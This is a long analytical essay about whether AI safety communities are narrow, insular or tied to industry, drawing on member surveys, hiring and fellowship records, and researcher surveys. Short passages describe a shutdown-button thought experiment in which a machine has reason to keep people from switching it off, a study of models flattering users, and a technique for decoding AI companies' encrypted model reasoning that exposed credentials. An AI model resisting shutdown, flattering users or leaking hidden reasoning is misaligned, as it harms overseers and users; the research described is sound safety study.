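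Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is legally obliged to balance its shareholders' profits against a public mission. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, chooses a majority of the board. After reading the whole filing, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz is a well-known rationalist blogger and an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, so his criticism counts a little against the idea that the communities can't find fault with Anthropic.

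Tallinn's case counts for more because he has so much to lose. In December 2026, a little over two weeks after the flotation, he told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people failed to keep AI under control, and said of AI helping to build more AI, "That process needs to stop". Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* that he would let companies go on selling their current models during a moratorium, but a ban on training new ones would probably still wipe out much of his shares' value. His fund's priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches.

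Tallinn and Moskovitz have very close ties to the AI industry, and both have publicly asked it to stop or slow down. Their requests disprove the strongest form of the complaint made by Williams and others, that shareholders stay silent to protect their money. But they don't answer the version that should worry the field more. Both men made their requests after their investments had helped Anthropic become one of the companies they want to restrain, and neither has enough votes to make it comply.

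## Who belongs: surveys of members

The demographic claim is that members come from a narrow, advantaged group and that this shapes how they see risks. It is mostly about members other than the few, very rich donors. Surveys of members suggest that the group is narrow, since most respondents are fairly young, highly educated white men and few are conservatives. The surveys provide much less evidence about whether members are advantaged, because hardly any of the questions concern money. They also give only weak support to the idea that members worry about AI because of their backgrounds.

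### Four surveys

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs the EA Survey, an opt-in survey of people who identify with effective altruism. The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents. Of those who gave their gender, 68.8% were men and 26.3% were women. Three-quarters of respondents were white, and the average age of all respondents was 32.4. 70% placed themselves left of centre and 4.5% right of centre. Almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the top 25. Nearly half of respondents were vegan or vegetarian.

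Scott Alexander surveys the readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, every year. In *Take the 2025 ACX Survey*, he told them to allow 20 to 30 minutes and offered free subscriptions to five of them, chosen at random. According to *ACX Survey Results 2025*, 5,975 people answered, and about 5,500 let him publish their responses. Respondents were 87.8% male and 86.8% white, and their average age was about 38. A graduate or professional degree was held by 50.6%. When asked for a party, 65% chose the Democrats and 10% the Republicans.

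A meetup organiser who doesn't work for LessWrong runs the forum's census and advertises it mostly on the forum. In 2024, 279 people answered over 33 days, half as many as the year before and less than a tenth of the 3,083 who answered in 2016. Of the 2024 respondents, 91.6% were male at birth and about 82% were white, and their average age was 32. The most common political labels were liberal (36%) and libertarian (28%), and 5% called themselves conservative.

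Only one of the four surveys targeted people who do AI safety research. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report answers from about 125 alignment researchers. Their employer, AE Studio, is a software company that also works on alignment. The company recruited nearly all the respondents through a post on LessWrong and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible participant. The sample was 84% male and mostly under 30. About 55% were progressive to some degree, and four people were conservative. About 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, but only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more.

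### Who answers

All four surveys are opt-in, so the people who care most about the community are the most likely to answer. In the LessWrong census, 27% of respondents said they had written a post that reached the front page. The organiser did not believe this was true of LessWrong's users in general, and attributed it to the kind of person who fills in a census. Respondents can also skip questions. Only 66 of the 279 gave an IQ score, and those scores averaged 137. People with unremarkable scores had less reason to report them, and many respondents had probably never taken a test.

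People who write a lot online can also differ from quieter readers. Alexander was surprised that 86% of his survey respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, because many comments under his posts on crime demand tougher punishment. Readers who neither comment nor fill in surveys may differ from both groups.

Nobody has a list of all effective altruists to check a sample against. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, a technical companion to the 2020 survey, identifies high non-response as a problem for describing the movement as a whole. The organisation suspects that less engaged members are less likely to take part.

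Opt-in bias could distort some survey figures much more than others, as a rough calculation from the 2024 results shows. The published percentages imply that about 55% of respondents rated themselves highly engaged (4 or 5 on a five-point scale). Of these, 42.4% said their main way of doing good was to work full time on an important cause, compared with 11.7% of the rest. If only a quarter of all effective altruists were highly engaged, the true share giving this answer would be about 19% (a quarter of 42.4% plus three-quarters of 11.7%), not the survey's 28.7%. But the share of the movement's resources that the average member would give to long-term causes would fall only from 35% to 32%.

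Surveys of blog readers are an especially poor guide to the people who work in AI safety. Only 12.7% of Alexander's respondents called themselves rationalists or LessWrongers without a qualification such as "sorta", and only 11.9% called themselves effective altruists without one. Three-quarters had never been to one of the blog's meetups. Even in the LessWrong census, only 41 of the 267 people who gave their field worked on AI or studied it.

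AE Studio's sample is the closest to the people critics have in mind, but it leaves out researchers who don't read LessWrong. Respondents who named their employers mentioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and several nonprofits and training programmes, but none named Google DeepMind or the British government's institute. The survey is two and a half years old, and the field has hired many people since.

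### Changes since 2014

Successive EA Surveys show how the movement's membership has changed. Men made up 75.9% of respondents in 2014 and 67.9% in 2018, and their share has since fluctuated between 66% and 71% without a clear trend. The white share has fallen more steadily, from 88.5% in 2017 to 75.0% in 2024, so the share of respondents who are not white has more than doubled. Members have also grown older since 2014, when their average age was 27.4.

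| Year | Men | White | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 75.9% | – | 27.4 |
| 2017 | 71.8% | 88.5% | 29.7 |
| 2018 | 67.9% | 83.4% | 31.0 |
| 2019 | 70.2% | 80.5% | 30.7 |
| 2020 | 70.5% | 81.5% | 29.7 |
| 2022 | 66.2% | 78.0% | 30.6 |
| 2024 | 68.8% | 75.0% | 32.4 |

The flat share of men may hide some change. Women make up a larger share of recent members than of those who joined long ago. The movement may have become better at recruiting women, or women may leave sooner than men, so that few remain from the early years. The second explanation would be worse for the movement, but a single survey isn't enough to distinguish between the two.

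The number of people answering the gender question fell by about 40% between 2022 and 2024, which makes small changes hard to interpret. For example, the share of respondents who identified as left rather than centre left dropped in that period. One reader of the results suggested that left-wingers had quit over the movement's scandals. The survey team checked this by tracking respondents who gave the same email address or account in both years.

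Of the left-wingers in the 2022 data, 77% could not be found in the 2024 data, compared with 73% of the centre left and 74% of the centre. Among the left-wingers who could be found in both, 27% had moved to the centre left, so changes of mind probably explain more of the drop in left-wingers than departures do. Right-of-centre members were the most likely to be missing (67 of 79, or about 85%), but the group was small, and some of them may have skipped the survey or used a different address.

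### Narrow compared with whom?

Whether the communities look unusual depends on the comparison. The General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of American adults, gives one benchmark.

| Group | Men | White | Black | Graduate or professional degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2024 | 45% | 70% | 18% | 14% |
| EA Survey, 2024 | 69% | 75% | – | – |
| Astral Codex Ten readers, 2025 | 88% | 87% | 0.6% | 51% |
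| LessWrong census, 2024 | 92% | 82% | 1.5% | 31% |

These comparisons are rough. Women make up about 51% of American adults, so the first row has too few men. Only half of the LessWrong respondents live in the United States, and the surveys treat Hispanic people differently. But these problems don't explain gaps as large as those in the sex ratio or in education.

The white share is less striking than critics might expect, especially among effective altruists, where it is only five percentage points above the American figure. The near absence of Black people is much more striking. They made up 17.6% of respondents to the General Social Survey, about 29 times their share of Alexander's readers. With so few Black members, people at a typical meetup might not notice the silence about Black communities that Silva and Oduro found in safety papers.

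In a large University College London survey of AI researchers, 81% were male and 71% had doctorates. Effective altruists are less male than the profession, and AE Studio's alignment researchers are about as male. Rationalists have less formal education than AI researchers, since only 9% of the LessWrong respondents had a PhD.

An AI safety institute with 100 employees would have 84 men if it matched AE Studio's sample. Hiring at random from the adults in the General Social Survey would give it about 45 men, 39 fewer. Hiring at random from AI researchers would give it about 81, and chance alone would usually produce anything from 73 to 89, so by that comparison the 84 men need no further explanation.

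But if half of the staff write about law and policy, and half of the people qualified for that work are women, the institute should expect about 41 men among its 50 engineers and 25 among its 50 policy staff, or 66 in total. It has 18 more than that, and someone should look at how it hires for the policy jobs.

A test of whether an employer treats applicants fairly should compare its staff with people who could do the work. Critics who say that a field lacks certain experiences are making a different complaint, and they can reasonably compare its members with the public. An institute can hire fairly from a profession that is four-fifths male and still have hardly anyone who has been stalked with the help of a phone. But that complaint applies equally to AI researchers who dismiss the idea that AI could cause extinction. If they and the researchers who worry about extinction are both mostly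 men, that cannot explain why the two groups disagree.

Respondents to the EA Survey could list up to five universities, so someone who spent a year at Oxford for a master's degree counts as having attended a top university. They most often named Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard. The movement has put a lot of effort into recruiting at famous universities, starting with Oxford, so the figures partly reflect where it looked for members. A fair benchmark would be the universities attended by graduates who go into research, consulting or government, since those jobs draw heavily on the same places, but nobody has made that comparison.

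### Nobody has asked about parents' money

When critics call these communities privileged, they usually mean more than that members are white, male and well educated. A programmer from a poor family who won a scholarship to Cambridge would look the same as a banker's son in every table above. To tell them apart, a survey would have to ask respondents what their parents earned, what their family owned, what kind of school they went to, and how long they could live on their savings.

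None of the four published reports gives figures on any of these. The LessWrong census has questions about height, blood donation, family religion and whether Yudkowsky would beat Alexander in a fight, but its results include nothing about parents' occupations. *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census Request for Comments* (2025) allots ten questions to sex and gender and three to work and education in the next round, and has no section on wealth or family background.

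A few surveys ask respondents about their own income. The 2020 EA data include it, but the 2024 demographics report doesn't. Alexander also asks about income, and in the public data he replaces incomes above $1 million with $1 million so that nobody can identify his richest readers. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 153 people gave an income. The median was $65,000, a quarter earned $20,000 or less, and 12 people earned more than $300,000. The census didn't ask directly about wealth, but 8 of 275 people described their employment status as independently wealthy.

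Income is a poor measure of privilege in a group with so many young people. Nearly a fifth of the LessWrong respondents were students. Two graduates might both report an income of $20,000 a year, but one has parents who would cover her rent if she asked, while the other sends money home every month. Only the first can comfortably move to Berkeley for a three-month fellowship with no job at the end of it. If many careers in AI safety begin with this kind of risk, the field could be unintentionally selecting for people with family money.

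One reader of the 2024 EA survey results asked the survey team to add questions on income and financial security. Advice to take an unconventional job or give away a tenth of one's income means something different to a person with no savings, and newcomers can't tell how financially secure the people advising them are. The team agreed that the questions would be interesting. They would not be hard to write. Employers in Britain often ask employees what job the main earner in their household did when they were 14. Most people can remember this and are willing to answer.

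The critics' claim that members are privileged is a guess until somebody asks members about their family backgrounds. It may well be right, since people who attend highly ranked universities come disproportionately from rich families in most countries. But nobody knows whether AI safety researchers had richer parents than other AI researchers, which is what would show whether AI safety is unusual.

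### Does background predict worry about AI?

Even a very narrow group could hold a sensible view of risk, so members' views need separate evidence. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan's summary of the 2024 EA Survey, reports that about 70% of respondents called AI risk a top or near-top priority, and just as many said so of global health and poverty. Asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave 35% to long-term causes, 37% to helping people in the near term and 24% to animals.

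Alexander's readers are more divided. When he asked them about existential risk from AI, 43% said they were somewhat or extremely worried, 35% were not very worried or not worried at all, and the rest were neutral. His readers are more male and whiter than effective altruists, yet they seem less concerned about AI. That is not what one would expect from the demographic claim, although the comparison proves little because the questions were different.

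The EA Survey offers a better test because it records both the backgrounds and the opinions of the same people. In the 2022 round, *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* reported that members were more likely to favour long-term causes if they were highly engaged, male, white or younger, after controlling for the other characteristics, which supports the critics. But the effect of background was much weaker in 2024, when, Ballan writes, demographics played a limited role and engagement was by far the strongest predictor. Women and non-binary people rated climate change and mental health higher than men did, and men would have given slightly more to long-term causes.

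The two rounds may not conflict. The earlier one had many more respondents, so it could detect smaller effects, and it measured support for long-term causes differently. Together, they suggest that members' priorities depend somewhat on background and much more on engagement. Highly engaged members would give 38.9% of resources to long-term causes, compared with 29.7% for everyone else. Rethink Priorities had already found in 2020 that support for these causes rose with engagement.

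Critics can reasonably reply, however, that adjusting for engagement may hide an effect of gender. Some women may come to an introductory meeting, find the talk of superintelligence absurd and never go back. Those who answer the survey will describe themselves as less engaged, and the rest won't be in the data. Once researchers adjust for engagement, the doubts of those who answered will look like a result of low engagement and gender will seem hardly to matter, even though it may have affected who stayed. A survey of members can compare the men and women who joined, but it can't show what the movement would believe if it had attracted different people.

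Members may come to worry about AI because they spend time with others who do, or people who already worry about it may become more engaged because the movement offers them jobs. There is some evidence that views change after people join. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* found that 42% of members had switched to a different cause since joining, and 57% of those who switched had moved away from global poverty. That fits the insularity claim better than the demographic one, because friends and reading would be changing people's minds whatever their background.

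In the 2024 survey, respondents also gave AI a higher priority if they accepted longtermism, were willing to back long shots, thought that most of the future's value would come from digital minds, or were less inclined to defer to mainstream experts. This roughly fits Gebru and Torres's theory of a TESCREAL bundle. But the average respondent was neutral about longtermism and mildly sceptical about digital minds, and most still put AI at or near the top. The bundle may help to explain why the most committed members prioritise AI, but many others seem to do so without accepting it.

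All these findings depend on how the question is worded. AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a cause, and they rated AI risk as less promising than global health or animal welfare. Rethink Priorities objected that its own, larger samples showed the opposite among the most involved members. More than 500 employees of the movement's organisations had put AI and biosecurity first. The results may differ partly because AE Studio asked how "promising" each cause was, while the EA Survey asks how much of the movement's resources it should get. Someone could think AI deserves the most money and still find a smaller, newer cause more promising.

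The evidence on background among alignment researchers is very limited. Berg and colleagues found that women were more likely than men to want the field to draw on other disciplines, and slightly less likely to think that researchers need training in computer science, mathematics or engineering. Women were also a little less inclined to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI rather than living alongside it. Critics predict differences of this kind, and these are between people doing the same job, which makes them more relevant than anything in the blog surveys. But men outnumbered women by about nine to one, so the results rest on roughly a dozen women, and the differences might have disappeared if three of them had not responded. Berg and colleagues call the study exploratory.

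A larger survey could settle much of this. It would need to reach AI safety staff through their employers instead of LessWrong, ask about their parents' jobs as well as their gender and race, and include people who went to a few meetings or finished a fellowship and then left. If those who left mostly came from poorer or less typical backgrounds and had ranked the risks differently, the critics would have much better evidence.

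## Who works on AI safety: career and hiring records

Career records can test the first half of the practice claim, that people who warn of AI catastrophe have not built AI systems. They suggest that the critics were right about the field's founders but are mostly wrong about its current technical researchers. Many of these researchers, however, learned to build AI only after they began to worry about it, some of them at the companies they worry about.

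### How many people work on it

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had about 300 full-time positions in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. In September 2025, his second estimate was about 600 technical positions and 500 others.

McAleese searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web. He then checked each one's website, staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made what he called an intuitive guess at how many people worked on safety. His total covers people at organisations known for AI safety. It leaves out university researchers who work on safety full-time but don't use the label, and many Chinese groups. He estimated 10 posts at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, while someone who works there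 estimated 18.

Other errors make the total too high. One version of the list counted the same organisation twice. The list also counted 25 posts at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a staff member there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. It includes 50 officials at the European AI Office and the AI Now Institute, which most people would class as AI ethics. So the 1,100 are certainly not all rationalists or effective altruists.

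McAleese's guesses for the frontier labs are especially uncertain. He estimated that OpenAI had 25 safety posts, 15 of them technical. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted about 373 safety staff at four labs, or 3.4% of their employees, with around 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Olson probably used a broader definition of safety work than McAleese. Replacing McAleese's figures for the labs with Olson's would raise the labs' share of the field from about a tenth to more than a quarter.

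The growth since 2022 is also smaller than it looks. Adding up the organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 gives about 400 technical posts for that year instead of 300, so part of the apparent doubling comes from a better search. (The 400 is itself too high, because it assumes that every organisation had its present staff from the day it opened.)

The number of trainees is the best guide to the field in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, two training organisations expected 300 fellows in policy and other non-research work this year, on top of the 2,000 in research. That is about twice the 1,100 people McAleese found in the whole field a year earlier, so they can't all get jobs in it unless it grows very fast. 80,000 Hours also writes that nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot Impact's courses now work full time on AI safety. If that figure and McAleese's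 total were both right, about nine in ten people in the field would have taken a BlueDot course. More likely, BlueDot counts jobs that McAleese would not, or the field is much bigger than 1,100.

### Nine well-known careers

The best-known people in the debate differ greatly in how much AI they have built.

| Person | Training | Work on AI systems | Worried about AI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | No degree | None in wide use | 2002 |
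| Nick Bostrom | Doctorate in philosophy | None in wide use | 2002 |
| Paul Christiano | Doctorate in computer science | Training models from human preferences | Student days |
| Dario Amodei | Doctorate in physics | Speech recognition, GPT-2, GPT-3 | 2013 |
| Chris Olah | No degree | Tools for seeing inside neural networks | 2016 |
| Shane Legg | Doctorate on machine intelligence | Co-founded DeepMind | 2008 |
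| Stuart Russell | Doctorate in computer science | Standard AI textbook, probabilistic reasoning | 2014 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Doctorate in AI | Neural networks since the 1970s | 2023 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Doctorate in computer science | Neural networks since the 1980s | 2023 |

Yudkowsky and Bostrom fit the critics' description. Bostrom is a philosopher, though he studied some computational neuroscience and ran an Oxford research institute until it closed in 2024. Yudkowsky's early designs for a thinking machine never became working systems.

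The claim that people who worry about AI lack practical experience building it is wrong about Christiano, Amodei, Olah and Legg. But at least three of them were worried before the work that made them famous. Amodei was talking to Yudkowsky about the danger about a year before he joined the Chinese company Baidu to work on speech recognition. Legg discussed the risk from superintelligent machines in his 2008 thesis, two years before he helped to found DeepMind. These people did not get the idea that AI was dangerous from building it, but they kept the idea even though their work gave them every chance to discover that it was naive. This is only weak evidence against the view that engineers know better, since by then all of them had built careers partly around the idea.

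Hinton and Bengio make a better test because they spent decades on neural networks before turning to AI safety. Hinton's main reason for changing his mind also came from engineering. Many copies of a digital model can each learn from different data, then pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their internal connections. This is far faster than passing on knowledge in sentences, as people have to. Hinton had long assumed that making computers more like brains would improve them, but he came to think that digital models might already learn better than brains do.

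Russell is harder to classify, because he began to warn the public in 2014, after nearly three decades as a professor, but the 2009 edition of his textbook already cited Yudkowsky. These researchers' experience also doesn't settle whether the fear of extinction is justified. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has built as much as they have, thinks it is misguided.

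Famous researchers are a poor sample of the people who work on AI safety. In an older set of interviews, a writer at Nonlinear, an effective altruist organisation, spoke to eleven less prominent safety researchers. All had studied science, engineering or mathematics. Three had dropped out of doctoral programmes, and nearly all the others had a doctorate or were working on one. All eleven were familiar with the rationalist or effective altruist communities, and most were active in at least one.

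Their stories mostly follow the same order as Amodei's. Alex Turner read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2017, during his doctorate in AI, and changed his topic and supervisor. Stephen Casper read it and moved from biology to machine learning. Ondrej Bajgar is closer to an exception. An article had persuaded him that AI would be very important, but he became worried about it gradually, while building language systems at IBM and going to big AI conferences.

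*The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, reports the funder's 2023 survey of people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Of those surveyed, 60% named a programme the funder supported among the four main influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. The funder chose whom to survey and was partly checking its own grants, so 60% may be too high for the whole field.

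Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research received *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He then took a master's degree in machine learning and started a doctorate to prepare for safety work. He knows how AI systems work, but he was worried about them before he learned this, so his opinion is weaker evidence than Bengio's.

### From proofs to experiments

AI safety work has changed even more than the people who do it. MIRI's researchers in Berkeley mostly wrote mathematics, because they wanted results that would hold for any sufficiently intelligent machine, whatever its design. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues tried to describe a machine that would let people switch it off.

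Suppose a machine gets 10 points for finishing its task and 5 points for shutting down when somebody presses a button. It scores higher if nobody presses the button, so it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutting down earns 15 points instead, the machine has a reason to get somebody to press the button straight away. The designers could make the two outcomes worth the same, but then the machine has no reason to keep the button working or to put one in any new machine it builds. Soares and colleagues found no solution that met all their requirements. Anyone can check the reasoning, but it does not show whether a system that engineers could build would behave like this.

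Two years later Christiano, Amodei, Legg and three colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code but easy to recognise. A person compared about 900 pairs of short clips, picking the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned to predict the person's choices, and the robot practised until that network rated its movements highly. OpenAI later used a version of this method to make ChatGPT follow instructions.

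Most safety research now looks more like experimental work on AI models than the kind of theory that MIRI used to do. In McAleese's 2025 list, about 12 of some 620 technical jobs were in that kind of theory. Three organisations that test models, METR, Apollo Research and the British government's institute, together had about 100. McAleese treats MIRI's technical programme as having closed in 2024 and lists MIRI again under advocacy, with five jobs.

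MATS, a training fellowship, features two papers on its page *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* that give an idea of current work. One is a 2023 study, co-written by a MATS fellow, of *sycophancy*, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Five leading AI assistants showed it on four kinds of writing task. The researchers traced it partly to the training method, which Christiano and his colleagues had developed for safety. People sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one, so the training taught models to flatter.

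The other paper, from August 2026, is closer to computer security. AI companies hide their models' step-by-step reasoning by returning it to customers as encrypted text. Alexander Panfilov, Joachim Schaeffer and colleagues found that they could give this text to a weaker model from the same company, which would decode and print it. They decoded 315,320 blocks of this text that developers had left in public code repositories, and recovered 182 credentials. They told the companies before publishing. This research required practical knowledge of how commercial AI systems work.

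The practice claim does hold for one kind of work, putting safety research into products. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said that frontier labs separate this job from the research itself. A change that makes a model refuse dangerous requests must not make it worse at writing code, following instructions or getting facts right. People can't study this work outside a frontier lab, and it usually takes years of software engineering experience, so the labs mostly give these jobs to engineers they already employ. A researcher at a nonprofit can publish good experiments for years without knowing whether a safety measure would work in a product that millions of people use.

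### Training at MATS

80,000 Hours writes that MATS started as a part-time project run by Stanford students. It has since become the field's best-known training programme. Fellows spend about three months on a research project with a mentor, usually in Berkeley or London, and can then apply for another six to twelve months of funded work. MATS has taken 631 researchers since late 2021. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, that cohort is the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS has also added an autumn cohort and now runs three a year.

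About 2,200 people applied to MATS for the summer of 2026, and about one in 18 received an offer. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the remaining applicants on the experimental research track. Research skills made up 50% of the score, machine-learning and software engineering 28%, soft skills 15% and mathematics 7%. Giving mathematics so little weight would have been unusual when choosing researchers for MIRI in 2014. About 600 applicants went on to the last stage, where mentors ranked the people who had applied to work with them.

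MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes in 2024. Of those who answered, 40% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% a master's and 20% a doctorate. Almost half had a job or internship in alignment or in *control*, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if its goals are bad. Another 29% did alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) worked on making AI more capable. Since starting at MATS, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong.

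Only 72 alumni (46%) answered, and people with good news are more likely to reply. About 56 of the 72 were working on alignment. The true share was between 36% and 90%, depending on how many of the 85 or so who did not reply were also working on it. Later figures fall within that range. MATS found that 61% of fellows in one 2024 extension programme were working full time on AI safety within five months. When MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, it said that about 80% of alumni worked in the field, and by September it gave a figure of 75%.

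A separate analysis of a 2025 alumni survey is much less useful, and it is not a reliable source for how many alumni went to the labs. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to take part. The results also contradict one another. For the latest cohort, the table lists 94% at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs, which is possible only if nearly everyone is counted in both categories. The written summary ranks connections and credentials above skills as benefits of the programme, but the table ranks skills first.

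Even a reliable figure of 75% would not show how many people MATS had brought into the field, because MATS chooses applicants who already want to work in AI safety. Researchers could learn more by following applicants who narrowly missed a place and comparing them with fellows who narrowly got one.

Some fellows also doubted that the programme had helped. One former machine-learning engineer thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, because the problems there were harder and went deeper into the software. This supports the critics a little, since it suggests that engineers can lose some practical depth by moving into safety.

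### Who can afford to try

Money should not be a great obstacle during the fellowship itself. MATS is offering $6,400 a month for winter 2027, up from $4,800 in 2023, and also pays for housing, meals and travel. Fellows can take part from home only in exceptional cases. People of any nationality may apply, and MATS says roughly half its fellows are international. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists other paid or free routes into the field, several of them for people changing careers. Most require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning.

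The months before and after a fellowship are more expensive. Applicants who need to learn machine learning and produce research to show a mentor usually do it unpaid. In one check of alumni profiles, about 15% of the MATS fellows had already done another AI safety fellowship. Across nine such programmes, 11% of fellows did another one afterwards, so some people move from one temporary stipend to the next without getting a permanent job. One former fellow told MATS that they had been applying for jobs in the field for years and now found living on short grants too stressful.

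In the same survey, 30% said they would have joined without a stipend. MATS mentions this to show how much people value the programme. It also suggests that quite a few fellows had savings, a job to go back to or someone to support them. Surveys of these communities have not asked about such advantages. The other 70% needed at least some pay, so the stipend has probably let in people who could not have come otherwise.

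Older applicants face different problems. A 24-year-old can move to Berkeley for twelve weeks more easily than a 45-year-old with a mortgage and two children at school. MATS's scoring system may also count against career changers. It multiplied the research score by 0.85 if an applicant's experience was in an adjacent field and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. An applicant who would otherwise get 80 out of 100 on everything would keep an overall score of 80 with directly relevant experience but drop to 64 with experience in a distant field. It is reasonable to prefer relevant experience, but people in the field who say they want outsiders should know how large this penalty is.

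In interviews, 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety made many complaints about hiring. They came from technology, law, government, healthcare and other fields, and had worked for 15 years on average. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting families. One went through eight hiring stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Another had spent nights and weekends building tools for testing AI, without pay. Some employers wanted several days of in-person work before making an offer, which is hard for anyone who needs a visa or already has a job.

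Applicants also struggled to work out what employers wanted. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that actually tested whether a candidate knew the community's events, programmes and vocabulary. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, had heard from several people that former officials were too rigid for AI safety. Insularity can affect hiring in these ways even when nobody means to exclude anyone.

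Most of these professionals came forward after reading an earlier article about how hard it is to enter the field, so people who found it easy are probably missing. One employer received 670 applications for a single job, and another found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in trial work. The employers who talked to MATS said that they had too few senior researchers to supervise beginners and could not risk a bad hire. They therefore relied on references from people they knew. An experienced newcomer might relieve the shortage of managers but is unlikely to have such a reference.

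Beginners may soon face higher barriers too. In the same interviews, employers expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years, as AI took over routine programming and experiments. They wanted people who could choose good research questions and notice when an AI system had written bad code, judgement that engineers have usually acquired by doing the routine work.

### Into the frontier labs

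Many people who train for AI safety go on to work at the frontier labs. Nina Panickssery, a former MATS fellow, studied under Evan Hubinger in 2023 and wrote a prize-winning paper on steering a language model by adjusting its internal activity. She then joined Anthropic, where Hubinger works, and has since mentored MATS fellows. MATS also lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta among the employers of its alumni.

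Careers like Panickssery's weaken the practice claim, because it is hard to accuse such people of theorising about systems they have never worked with. Safety researchers at a frontier lab can work directly on its newest models and learn from the engineers who build them, and some later take that knowledge to nonprofits or governments.

The same careers are good evidence for the industry-ties claim. The mentor who teaches a fellow may work for a lab, the lab may then offer the fellow a job, and a reference from a known researcher counts for more than almost anything else on an application. A fellow who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to be tactful about the company long before it pays them a salary or gives them shares. Olson counts about one in thirty lab employees as safety staff, so they may have trouble changing a company's direction from inside.

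The strength of this evidence depends on what people do once they get there. Only one person in the 2024 survey worked on capabilities, but MATS later named three alumni who did, two of whom had not replied in time to be counted. Two of the three worked on pretraining at Anthropic, and one of those two combined it with alignment. The person who checked the profiles of more than 600 fellows from nine programmes estimated that about 4.5%, or 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. That estimate was quick and relied partly on AI tools.

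The highest figure comes from someone at MATS, who commented under *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that alumni in safety jobs outnumbered those in capabilities jobs by eight to one. If that ratio held for all 631 participants, and 75% of them worked in safety, about 60 would be helping to make AI more powerful.

Defenders of the programmes argue that they are worthwhile even though some participants go on to work on capabilities. One commenter imagined a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. A programme that sent 500 people to each group would change the ratio from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1, and MATS sends far more people to safety than to capabilities. This argument assumes that the balance between the two groups is what matters. If safety researchers mainly need time, 500 more people building powerful AI could do harm even as the ratio improved.

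The eight-to-one figure also depends on being able to tell the two kinds of work apart. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026), Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, discussed how blurred the line has become. The method behind the robot's backflip was safety research, and it also helped to turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. An Anthropic employee who makes Claude more reliable may both reduce the chance of a disaster and increase the company's sales.

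Another commenter raised a larger objection, writing that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came out of earlier efforts to interest people in existential risk, and that if the labs count as results of those efforts, the efforts have probably done more harm than good. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that anyone who blames the movement for the labs must also credit it for the wider concern about catastrophic risk, and that without it the world would have faced much the same AI systems with less preparation. This reply deserves some caution because it can't be tested and the grantmaker's job is to fund more recruiting.

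The MATS training programme publishes the names of its alumni's employers, but not how many alumni work for each, how many are on safety teams, or how many joined a lab to work on safety and later moved to another team. One reader of the study of nine fellowships said the biggest unanswered question about these programmes is what share of alumni work at frontier labs and what they do there. MATS already surveys its alumni, so it could answer much of this by adding two questions and publishing the totals.

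## What AI researchers and engineers think of the risk

Many people who warn about AI have built it, but their careers don't show what their colleagues think. If people worried about catastrophe because they were unfamiliar with engineering, those who build AI would rarely share the worry. Surveys seem to conflict on whether they do. In one, about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. In another, more than a third gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

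### Two large surveys

The 3% comes from the large University College London (UCL) survey reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team collected the names of people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, picked 99,516 at random and wrote to them in the summer of 2024. They analysed responses from 4,260 people, 4.3% of those invited. Of them, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the team sorted the answers into about 50 categories. The table shows some of these categories.

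| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
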